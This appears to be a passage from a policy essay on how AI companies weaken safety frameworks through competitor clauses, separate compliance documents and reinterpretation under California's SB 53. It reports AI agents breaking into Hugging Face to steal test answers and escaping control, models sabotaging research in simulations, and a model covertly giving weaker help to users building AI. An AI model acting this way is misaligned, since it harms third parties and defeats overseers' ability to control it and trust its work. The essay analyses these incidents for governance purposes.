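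Now suppose 90% of the harm people would do with the company's unprotected model would have happened through the rival's system anyway. Only a tenth of the 0.9 points is then new, so dropping the safeguards adds about 0.09 points. The argument therefore depends much more on substitution, meaning how much of the harm would have come from somewhere else, than on how dangerous the rival's system is.

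OpenAI doesn't define a "meaningful" increase in risk. If "meaningful" meant a twentieth of the existing risk, about 0.1 points in this example, the company would have to show that nearly 90% of the harm was replaceable. None of the clauses gives a method for estimating that share.

People who want to misuse a model can plausibly switch to a rival's if the company's refuses, since someone who wants help making a pathogen needs only one model. But the rival's model has to be about as capable and as easy to get. A company with the best model on the market has a weak case for relaxing its safeguards on these grounds, because attackers have nothing equally good to switch to. A company also can't make this case by citing a system that a rival has developed but not released, although OpenAI's clause covers such systems.

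It is much less plausible for a system that acts against its own developer. If a rival's model sabotages the rival's research, the company's model can still sabotage the company's own. The risks might still be correlated, for example because both companies trained their models with the same flawed method. Both catastrophes would then tend to happen together, and dropping the safeguards would add less than 0.88 points. But to claim this, a company would need evidence of a shared flaw, which would be a strong reason to keep the safeguards.

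Google DeepMind partly respects this distinction. It considers other models' protections when it assesses misuse, but not in the equivalent test for models that can automate AI research. OpenAI's clause covers all of its tracked categories, including AI self-improvement, where the argument for relaxing safeguards is weakest.

### Small additions add up

Other companies can reason this way too. The table shows what happens if five companies, each with the same figures, drop their safeguards because of the same rival. The rows with substitution rest on the simplifying assumption that the additions don't overlap.

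| Share of the harm that would have happened through the rival anyway | Added by one company | Added by five companies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 points | 4.3 points |
| Half | 0.44 points | 2.2 points |
| 90% | 0.09 points | 0.4 points |

With no substitution, five companies raise the total risk from about 2.5% to 6.8%. Even with 90% substitution, they increase the rival's 2% risk by roughly a fifth, although each can truthfully report that it added very little.

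Marginal risk also depends on the order in which companies drop their safeguards. Once one company has followed an unprotected rival, the next can point to two unprotected systems, so more of the harm it enables would have happened anyway. By the fifth company, the marginal risk may be close to zero. If the original rival then fixes its system, attackers can move to any of the other five, so the world gains little and the rival can argue that its own safeguards are now pointless. Restoring safeguards at all six companies would remove most of the risk, but a test of marginal risk applied to one company at a time can't show this, because each company achieves little by restoring its safeguards alone.

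### The case for the clauses

Anthropic defends competitor clauses by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Karnofsky, another defender, adds that some companies close behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he doesn't think one company could start a general slowdown by pausing first. He also thinks a company in the lead is more credible when it calls for everyone to slow down.

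These are arguments against a company pausing by itself, which would set it back far more than most safeguards do. A classifier that blocks questions about pathogens uses some computing power and annoys some legitimate users, but a company is unlikely to lose its lead by running one. The arguments apply much better to safeguards that could delay a model for months or years, such as security against the most capable states. METR's original exception covered only a company that continued scaling, but the clauses at OpenAI and Google can apply to a minor safeguard such as a filter as easily as to a pause.

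Google DeepMind writes that the social value of some protections is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied", which could also be a reason to relax safeguards that take little effort. This is true of misuse, as the 90% example shows, but the remaining tenth of the harm is still worth preventing if a filter can do it with little effort.

### The objections

Critics fear a race downward, in which each company cites another's weaker safeguards to justify weakening its own. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent this. If every company made the same promise, two of them couldn't keep undercutting each other, but Google hasn't made it. Suppose a careless developer releases a model with no safeguards, and OpenAI lowers its own until they are only slightly better. Google could then cite two similar models with few protections, and it could still cite OpenAI's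 if the careless developer later improved its safeguards.

Karnofsky accepts that loosening a policy can send this kind of signal, but thinks a sudden, last-minute exception would send a worse one than an early, principled revision. That is a fair argument against waiting to invoke a clause, but it doesn't support OpenAI or Google, whose frameworks still have such clauses.

Another objection is that the company itself decides whether it may relax its safeguards. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on what the framework's text permits, as opposed to what it claims. The competitor clause fits that conclusion, since its main protection is OpenAI's own finding that overall risk won't meaningfully rise. Williams and Freund had a similar worry about Anthropic's old exception.

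Even an honest company may not know enough to judge whether a competitor is riskier. Karnofsky writes that it is "very hard" for Anthropic to know the state of its competitors' safeguards and, to a significant extent, what their models can do, especially models they use only internally. He gives this as a reason to make fewer promises that depend on competitors. For example, a promise to pause unless rivals had proved they were careful could force a very costly pause that nobody thought wise.

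This lack of knowledge affects the clauses in opposite ways. OpenAI needs rigorous confirmation before it can lower its safeguards, so if it can't find out what a rival is doing, the safeguards stay. Anthropic's promises in Appendix A apply only when it has clear or strong evidence, so without it Anthropic has no duty to delay. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information and will have to use its best judgment. It hopes careful companies will publish proof of their safety work, which would make the promises easier to trigger, but a careless company, or one with something to hide, has no reason to help.

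The public may also get little in return. METR and Anthropic both expected a company to warn governments if it used its exception. Karnofsky now thinks METR's text overestimated how clearly tests would show danger. After its biology tests, for example, Anthropic could not show that the risk was low or that it was high. A company in that position might lower its safeguards and warn the government as promised, but fail to convince anyone of the danger.

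### Is relaxing under a clause a modification?

Suppose the invented company's January framework requires safeguard S (the screening classifiers and outside testing) "unless similar models are publicly available with few protections". The company releases a model with S in March. In June a rival releases a similar model without classifiers, and in July the company switches off its own classifiers without changing the framework.

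California's SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material modification "to its frontier AI framework" to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. A company that uses an exception already in its framework has no modified framework to publish. It would argue that it followed the text, exception included, and it would probably win. If it had deleted S in July instead, it would have had to publish the new text and its reasons. The company can therefore avoid explaining its later decision by writing the exception early. The public can read the exception in January but may never learn that the company used it.

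The Attorney General could counter that a written decision to switch off the classifiers modifies the framework even if the published document stays the same, because SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. Courts must also construe the act liberally. But a court might be reluctant to accept this reading, because it would turn many routine internal decisions into modifications.

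Other parts of SB 53 cover some of the gap:

- The company must meet its clause's conditions. If it relied on a rival's carelessness without checking, it broke its own framework and could face a penalty. This is hard to prove when the clause only requires the company to "assess" something.
- If the clause promises a public announcement, as OpenAI's does, that promise is enforceable too, provided it is in the document the company designated for SB 53.
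- A transparency report must describe the steps the company took to follow its framework. But the company owes one only when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and switching off a separate classifier may not count as modifying the model.
- If the company's website still tells readers that classifiers screen every request, that statement could now be misleading.

None of these would reliably reveal that a company had relaxed its safeguards only for internal use. According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed assessments of internal use from the public disclosure requirements, and the summaries companies send to the state are confidential.

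SB 53 rules out one version of the marginal-risk argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in a similar form, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model". So a company can't claim that a risk falls outside the law because a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. The company must still assess the risk and describe how it handles it, but the act doesn't require it to keep any particular safeguard.

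How much this matters today depends on whether each clause is in a voluntary policy or in the document the company uses to comply with the law. OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's Appendix A are both in voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates for California's SB 53, has no competitor clause and refers to the "scale and probability of harm", which seems to mean total risk. Google doesn't appear to have a separate compliance document, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. If so, its competitor provisions are part of the text that California enforces, and Google can rely on them and still comply.

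### How a law could close the gap

The simplest fix is to amend the statute so that a developer counts as materially modifying its framework whenever it relies on another developer's conduct to apply weaker safeguards than the framework would otherwise require. The existing duty to publish a justification would then apply. New York and Illinois copied California's wording, so they would need the same amendment, although New York's new office might be able to make the change by rule.

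This works well for a clause like OpenAI's, which the company would invoke at a definite moment, but less well for one like Google's, where rivals' protections are one consideration among several and staff may never explicitly invoke the clause. For clauses like Google's, the law could require every transparency report to state whether, and how much, other developers' systems affected the decision. Anthropic already promises something close to this in its Risk Reports.

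The law should also cover changes to models already on the market. One example is OpenAI's promise, for models under the EU's AI Act, to update its report on a model if something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the risks. Switching off a safeguard that the report relied on would seem to require an update, even if the framework had not changed.

A useful justification for relaxing a safeguard would give the total risk as well as the marginal risk, since a company that reports only marginal risk can make a large risk look small. It would also estimate how much of the harm would have happened anyway, and set a date for restoring the safeguard or making the case again. Detailed evidence about which model has the weakest protections should go to a regulator in confidence, because publishing it would help attackers.

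A regulator could also check the evidence by asking the rival, which companies can't do. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that developers show how they have reduced their risks and answer to an agency with the authority to act on the results. An agency that received this information from every large developer would know whether a claim about a competitor was true. It could also require the competitor to improve, which would remove the reason for the exception. That wouldn't work for a developer outside its jurisdiction or a model whose weights anyone can already download. Companies will have the best argument for relaxing their safeguards in those cases.

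Legislators could limit the exception to misuse. A company could then argue that attackers would have used another model anyway, but it couldn't cite a rival's carelessness as a reason to relax the safeguards meant to stop its own model from acting against it.

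## Can a company's duties weaken without an amendment to its legal framework?

Outsiders can at least read a competitor clause in the framework in advance. A company can also put its stronger promises in a second document that the law doesn't enforce, or interpret an unclear promise narrowly once it affects a model. Neither changes its legal framework, so California's rule on material modifications may never apply. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep a second document, and OpenAI has been in two public disputes since February 2026 over what its framework requires.

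### One document for the law and one for everything else

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control over them. It sorts models' capabilities into tiers and explains the company's approach to mitigating each risk. Anthropic said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy and reflect what it thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

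OpenAI has made the same split. Its Frontier Governance Framework serves as its SB 53 framework and as the public summary of its framework for the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework, partly for situations where, it says, "our internal practices go beyond current legal requirements".

OpenAI's two documents describe the highest level of cyber capability in nearly the same words but attach different consequences to it. The Preparedness Framework calls this level Critical, and in it OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches it until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the standard for that level. The Frontier Governance Framework calls the level Tier 3 and contains no promise to halt. Under that framework, OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, and it may approve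 further development and internal use if the risk is within them. A state lawyer could argue that this requires OpenAI to stop development when the risk is too high, but because OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable, the lawyer would have to show that its judgment was wrong, not just that a model had reached Tier 3.

Anthropic's two documents differed in a similar way. When the company published its compliance framework, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy still contained the promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher of the Midas Project, the watchdog group, calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" and says it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. If Gallagher is right, the state could check whether Anthropic had assessed a model against the tiers,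 but couldn't point to a safeguard that any tier required.

The compliance documents aren't weaker in every respect. OpenAI's covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk the company removed from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, though OpenAI describes its approach as "exploratory". In the same document, the company also promises to show material updates to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days.

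### Did dropping the pause promise engage SB 53?

SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53's rule on material modifications probably didn't apply, because it covers changes to a developer's "frontier AI framework" and Anthropic had named a different document as its framework. Anthropic published a long explanation of the change, but a single sentence or no explanation at all would probably also have been lawful.

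The Attorney General could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy also fits SB 53's definition of a framework, whatever Anthropic calls it. This would have changed little in February, since Anthropic had published its reasons anyway. It would matter much more if a company broke its voluntary policy without amending it, because the state could then seek a penalty. But a court might hesitate to treat every safety document a company publishes as binding when the company has clearly said which one it wrote for the statute.

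SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers statements outside the compliance framework. If Anthropic had left the pause promise on its website after privately deciding to ignore it, the promise could have been misleading even though it was in a voluntary policy. But a promise isn't false just because the company later withdraws it publicly. SB 53 therefore gives people some protection if a company lies about its voluntary policy, but almost none if the company openly weakens it.

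This also limits Anthropic's claim that SB 53 stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. In context, Anthropic was referring to "achievable transparency practices" that responsible developers already followed. A promise to publish risk assessments fits that phrase, but a promise to stop training a model doesn't. Within two months, it was clear that the law did not protect a promise to pause training.

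Neither company appears to have published a justification for revising its compliance framework, perhaps only because neither has made a material change. This is hard to check, because a company doesn't have to explain a change it considers immaterial, and OpenAI's document has no date or version number.

OpenAI may already have made one large change, though. SB 53 required a published framework from January 1, 2026, and OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework in May. It is unclear which document it used to comply with the law before then. If it was the Preparedness Framework, the switch removed the promise to halt development from the text that California enforces. That would be a material modification on any sensible reading of the term, and OpenAI would have had to give the public a justification. The newer document's introduction explains in general terms why the two differ,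 which might be enough, but it doesn't list the promises that the state could no longer enforce.

### Is it reasonable to keep two documents?

Companies have a practical reason to keep their own safety policies separate from those written to comply with the law, because the legal definitions may not suit their planning. SB 53 covers models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power and harms above a certain size, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI points out that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on a legal computing threshold. A policy written only for the statute might not cover a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous.

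A second reason is that enforcement discourages ambitious promises. Suppose the invented company wants to promise that outside experts will test every model for eight weeks before release, and expects to keep this promise nine times out of ten. Breaking it would cause some embarrassment if it were in a voluntary policy, but in a compliance framework it could lead to a penalty of up to $1 million and an investigation. The company's lawyers will therefore probably suggest promising four weeks or "appropriate" testing. The public may be better off with an eight-week promise that the company usually keeps than with either of these.

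The objection is that companies can use this freedom for their most important promises. A safety framework is largely meant to settle what a company will do when a model becomes extremely dangerous, and both companies made their clearest promises about that in the document that the law doesn't cover. In Gallagher's view, Anthropic designed its compliance framework to be easy to pass, so she expects an auditor to find that the company follows it. She worries that other developers will copy the approach because the company with the strongest reputation for safety has used it.

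Her claim about Anthropic's intentions is hard to prove, and the company's stated reasons are plausible. But whatever Anthropic intended, an audit of the thinner document will miss many of the company's safety promises, which is a problem if the statute is supposed to hold companies to them. Separation is easier to defend for experimental goals, such as those in Anthropic's Roadmap, than for the consequences of reaching the highest thresholds.

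Keeping two documents also makes it hard for the public to know which promises are binding. In February 2026, Nolan described the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding in California (*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026). In July, Nolan called the same framework a voluntary commitment (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, 2026). Both descriptions could be right if OpenAI changed its legal framework in between, but few readers would have noticed the change.

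Legislators could reduce this confusion by requiring each compliance framework to list the places where the company's other published policies promise more. The company could keep those stronger promises voluntary, but it would have to tell the public which ones they were.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also narrow a duty by interpreting it. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to the model's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable. But the model had met the company's threshold on all three cyber tests, including one in which it completed 80% of a set of attacks on simulated networks, up from 53% for the previous Codex model. OpenAI therefore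 couldn't rule out a High rating and applied one as a precaution.

Among the duties the framework attaches to a High rating is having safeguards against misalignment before using the model on a large scale inside the company. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or otherwise works against the developer's intentions. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had rated the model High and gone ahead without the required safeguards, breaking a promise that SB 53 made binding.

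OpenAI answered that the safeguards weren't required. In a note near the end of the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any High cyber model needed them for internal use. It said it meant that a model needs them when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It promised to make this clearer in future versions.

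The two readings differ only for a model with High cyber capability but no demonstrated long-range autonomy, which is how OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex. Only the Midas Project's reading requires the safeguards for such a model.

This mattered because OpenAI admitted that its existing measures fell short of what a required safeguard would have to do. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but it checked the model's actions only after they had happened. OpenAI wrote that this didn't prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate" for a formal report on the safeguards for internal use. It did think the monitoring showed that the model had a low tendency to be misaligned.

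OpenAI's reading makes sense as a theory of risk, because a model that can break into computers but loses track of its aim after an hour probably can't sabotage a research programme or copy itself to another company's servers. That is a good reason to add the condition, but it doesn't show that the text already contained it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. The Midas Project added that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before releasing the model.

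### Did the model have long-range autonomy?

Even if OpenAI's reading was right, someone still had to decide whether the model could work independently for long periods. OpenAI said it had no robust tests for this and no settled threshold, so it used substitutes such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. A spokesperson told Nolan that these substitutes indicated the model lacked long-range autonomy, and that the company's experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

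Some of the evidence in the system card pointed the other way. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making new discoveries after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model was better than earlier ones at sabotaging AI research in a simple simulation, though it rarely acted deceptively. But the model solved none of the challenges in a harder test of multi-stage attacks run by the security company Irregular, so the evidence doesn't clearly settle the matter.

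OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence that the model had it. If OpenAI had applied the first approach to both conditions, it would probably have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the duty. The new reading therefore added a condition to the duty and let OpenAI treat weak evidence about that condition as a reason not to act.

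The legal position remains unclear, partly because it is uncertain which document was then OpenAI's framework under SB 53. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident that it complied with the law. If the Preparedness Framework was that framework, a court would have to decide what the document required. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied. But the exemption applies only to the ban on misleading statements, so it wouldn't excuse a failure to apply the safeguards. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no court or agency appears to have ruled on the dispute since.

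### Readings at xAI and Google

Other companies' frameworks have caused similar disputes. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI said that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. The company could dispute which models the limit covered even though the limit itself was a precise number on a named test.

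The Google dispute concerned what counts as a new model. Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the evaluations of that model applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further evaluations and found the update safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, which made the Midas Project suspect that Deep Think had been running on a new model.

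Google may have done all the testing it promised. But SB 53 was in force by then. If Google has no separate compliance document, it was interpreting text that California enforces when it decided what "material increase" meant. It is uncertain whether OpenAI was also interpreting text that California enforces.

### Did an internal OpenAI model reach Critical?

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke into Hugging Face while trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Outside experts soon asked whether the unreleased model had reached the Critical level, which would have required OpenAI to halt its development.

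A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Calvin said the model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading. But he noted that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the attack might not have included the most severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. When Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models met the definition, a spokesperson said only that the company was reviewing the incident and would publish a technical report.

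Johnston's doubt concerns only the first way of reaching Critical. The second has no severity requirement. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, so they arguably had even less direction than the definition allows. That would leave the questions of whether their strategy was novel and whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target, which the framework's definition of Critical doesn't resolve.

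OpenAI never rated the unreleased model Critical. In August it said that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) described Astra, which had no part in the attack, as the first model OpenAI was "designating" Critical. The evidence included Astra turning an ordinary user account into full control of a well-defended operating system, the kind of ability Johnston had thought the text might require. The text therefore has a consistent reading under which Astra was Critical and the Hugging Face models weren't. But OpenAI's September account didn't explain why the unreleased model fell short, and outsiders can't tell whether the company applied that reading or never rated the model against the Critical definition.

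OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the incident and held back its largest training run until August 28 while it strengthened its security. It also deactivated the unreleased model, according to Fortune (2026). These steps may have done as much for safety as a formal halt would have. But because OpenAI took them voluntarily, it didn't have to show that it had met the Critical standard before resuming.

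The July dispute probably had little to do with SB 53. By then OpenAI had its Frontier Governance Framework, which defines the highest cyber level the same way but doesn't promise to halt development. It also mostly covers models OpenAI has deployed externally, and covers internal use only "in some cases". Even if a court had agreed with Calvin about the definition, the state would have struggled to enforce the pause. OpenAI's silence about the rating and its use of two documents both made enforcement harder.

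SB 53's rules on incident reports didn't help either, because they didn't cover the attack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on August 10 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to Mission Local.

### California sues under older laws

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law on public nuisances, such as conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community. The caption does not cite SB 53.

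In its opening pages, the state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control when it had missed or ignored signs that its AI agents were escaping. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Those policies could include the Preparedness Framework, but the state mentions no framework or threshold in these pages. There, it mainly argues that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

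OpenAI disputes the state's case. A spokesperson said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. The spokesperson also pointed to reports OpenAI had published and safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet decided whether the state is right.

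The state's claims, as it introduces them, don't require a court to decide what Critical means or whether a model had long-range autonomy. A court can ask whether OpenAI misled people and whether its testing endangered the public. OpenAI can't change the answer to either question by amending a framework or reading one more narrowly. It also matters little whether a misleading statement appeared in a voluntary policy or one required by law. The state's choice of laws doesn't show that OpenAI complied with SB 53, and the state could also use a breach of SB 53 as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

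These older laws also have limits. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. It also wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost the company far more. A framework is supposed to make a company act before anyone is harmed, but this suit came four months after the attack and would have been much harder to bring if the models had escaped without harming anyone.

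The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. It says the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If the Attorney General can't get those records after a known attack, an outside group reading a system card has little chance of learning how a company interpreted its framework.

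### When should a new reading count as a modification?

California's SB 53 doesn't specify whether reinterpreting a framework counts as modifying it. A company would argue that it has nothing to publish because the text hasn't changed. But if OpenAI had added "when the model also has long-range autonomy" to its duty on misalignment safeguards, the edit would clearly have been material, because it would have removed that duty for every model rated High for cyber capability that lacked such autonomy. The note in the system card had the same practical effect on GPT-5.3-Codex.

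A new reading of a framework should count as a material modification if it leads the company to apply weaker safeguards than a reasonable outsider would have expected from the published text. The same test distinguishes changes that loosen a framework from those that clarify it, and it applies even if the company is sincere. OpenAI may well have meant "in conjunction with" from the start, but the public could rely only on the published text.

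The test would cover decisions about what a rule means, but not decisions about whether a model meets it. Companies constantly have to decide whether test results are good enough, and a duty to publish each decision would make the important ones hard to find. OpenAI's note about GPT-5.3-Codex was the first kind of decision, and its finding that the model lacked long-range autonomy was the second. Some decisions are harder to place. When xAI decided that its honesty limit didn't apply to a coding model, it could have said it was only classifying the model. But the decision set a rule, because its reasoning would also exempt every future coding model.

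If a company says it will rewrite its framework to match its reading, as OpenAI did, that is an easily checked sign that the reading has already changed what outsiders can expect. The 30 days to publish the revised wording and a justification should start on the day the company first relies on that reading. For GPT-5.3-Codex, that day was no later than February 5, so OpenAI would have had until March 7.

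Companies might stop explaining how they read their duties if they expected candour to bring a penalty. OpenAI volunteered its note, and without it outsiders would have known much less about how the company had interpreted its duty. This risk is serious, but companies would only have to publish the new wording and a reason, and OpenAI had already done a good part of that. Penalties should apply to companies that rely on a reading without disclosing it. Regulators would need access to internal decisions to identify these companies.

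The dispute over the Critical threshold needs a different rule, because OpenAI didn't announce a new interpretation of that threshold. A law could require a company, after a serious incident, to say whether the models involved had reached each relevant threshold and, if not, which part of the definition they failed to meet. Under such a law, OpenAI might have answered that the exploits weren't severe enough, or that Hugging Face wasn't a hardened target. Outsiders could then have compared that answer with OpenAI's later decision about Astra.

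### Who should settle what the text means?

At present the company decides first, and its decision often stands because nobody else makes one. Gallagher points out that no independent body can resolve a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex before a company releases a model. A California court could resolve such a dispute after the release if the Attorney General sued, but by then the company might have replaced the model several times.

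In contract law, when a term remains ambiguous, a court may read it against the party that wrote it. Courts could at least adopt a similar default rule for frameworks, which would have required OpenAI to apply the misalignment safeguards until it fixed the wording. Companies would then have a reason to find and correct ambiguities before a release.

But this rule would be harder on companies that write precise promises than on those that write vague ones, because a phrase like "appropriate safeguards" has no strict reading for a court to prefer. The rule would also give companies another reason to leave detailed promises out of their compliance frameworks, which already contain fewer of them. It would work better alongside a minimum level of detail, such as New York's requirement that companies describe "in detail" how they handle each topic.

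An auditor could help, but wouldn't be a good final judge. Under the Illinois law, an auditor who finds two possible readings will have to choose one to say whether the company complied. The company will probably have paid for the audit and may strongly prefer one answer. The auditor could instead report both readings and the result under each. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the auditor would have reported that OpenAI complied if the duty applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, and didn't comply if High cyber capability was enough to trigger it.

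Gallagher suggests a model from accounting. In the United States, an expert non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the standards that auditors check companies against, rather than the companies themselves. A federal regulator oversees the board. A similar body for AI could settle disputed terms for the whole industry. But the accounting model works because every company uses the same standards. If each AI developer keeps its own definitions, the body would have to interpret a dozen documents, and an answer about what OpenAI means by "Critical" might be useless for interpreting Google's equivalent.

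A public agency that answers questions about a framework before a release would be quicker to set up. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission do something similar when a company asks whether they would recommend action against a planned transaction. An AI developer that found an ambiguity could send the agency the text, its preferred reading and the facts about the model. The agency would reply within, say, two weeks and publish its answer without the confidential details, though a court could still overrule that answer.

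This would give the agency less power than a right to approve amendments, because it could only interpret the existing text. In February it might have told OpenAI that High cyber capability was enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI could then have applied them, delayed its internal use of the model, or added the condition about long-range autonomy to its framework. If that framework was its legal one, adding the condition would have been a material modification, and OpenAI would have had to publish the new text with a justification.

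## Should the law demand reasons and advance notice?

Even if an agency decides what a framework means, the company can still rewrite it. Legislators could require companies to explain their changes properly or announce them before they take effect, without giving anyone the power to refuse a change. California already requires companies to give a reason within 30 days of a material modification, but almost any truthful sentence meets that requirement, and companies can make the change before they explain it.

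### How published reasons are meant to work

Published reasons are supposed to restrain companies by prompting readers to respond. Journalists can report that a company has dropped a promise, employees can object or leave, and investors can ask whether the change will lead to lawsuits. Lawmakers can cite the change as evidence that companies don't keep voluntary promises. A company that expects these reactions may decide against a change it would be embarrassed to explain.

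Companies do sometimes back down. In June 2026 Anthropic set its new model, Claude Fable 5, to give less effective help with building frontier language models, without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card. AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", and it dropped the secrecy, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic kept the limits, though Willison would have liked it to drop them too.

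OpenAI moved just as fast that spring, announcing a deal with the Pentagon late on a Friday. By the following Monday, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded that the rush looked "opportunistic and sloppy". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026), he said the company was working on additions to the agreement, including one to ensure its AI isn't used for domestic surveillance of Americans.

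Neither case involved a safety framework, and both decisions were fairly easy to revise. The critics of the Fable 5 limits also included customers, whom a company has reason to please. When a company loosens a safety framework, most of the people it exposes to more risk are not its customers, and reversing the change could delay a model by months.

The record on frameworks is less encouraging. Almost all mainstream coverage of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy described the company as abandoning or walking back its core safety promises, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), but Anthropic kept the change. It had probably already accepted that it would be criticized, since Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the day of the release that he expected some people to be upset. Readers' comments did lead to version 3.1, but it didn't restore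 the promise to pause. OpenAI also didn't change its position on GPT-5.3-Codex after the Midas Project's complaint. The group's founder told Nolan that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

Reasons can be useful even when the company doesn't back down. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on, but he thanked it for saying so in advance, which he considered more honest than breaking them silently later. The warning let people who had counted on a pause stop relying on it. The Attorney General can also compare a written reason with the company's internal emails, and a misleading reason could violate SB 53.

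Candour attracts attention. Anthropic explained version 3.0 at length and got bad headlines, while a company that publishes one dull sentence may get none. If the law lets companies decide what a justification contains, it rewards them for saying little.

### What a good justification would contain

To judge a change, a reader needs the old and new text side by side, the evidence the company relied on, the effect the company expects on risk, the alternatives it rejected, and any serious internal dissent. The table compares the companies' published explanations of three changes with this standard.

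| | Anthropic 2.2: insiders excluded | Anthropic 3.0: promise to pause removed | OpenAI 2: persuasion removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new text | Yes, in a marked-up version | No | No |
| Evidence | An argument about likely attackers, without data | Biology tests, a laboratory trial and a RAND report | A general reference to testing, experts and experience |
| Effect on risk | "Does not significantly affect the risk level" | An argument about the world as a whole, with no estimate for Anthropic's own models | Not stated |
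| Alternatives | None | One | None |
| Dissent | None reported | None reported | None reported |

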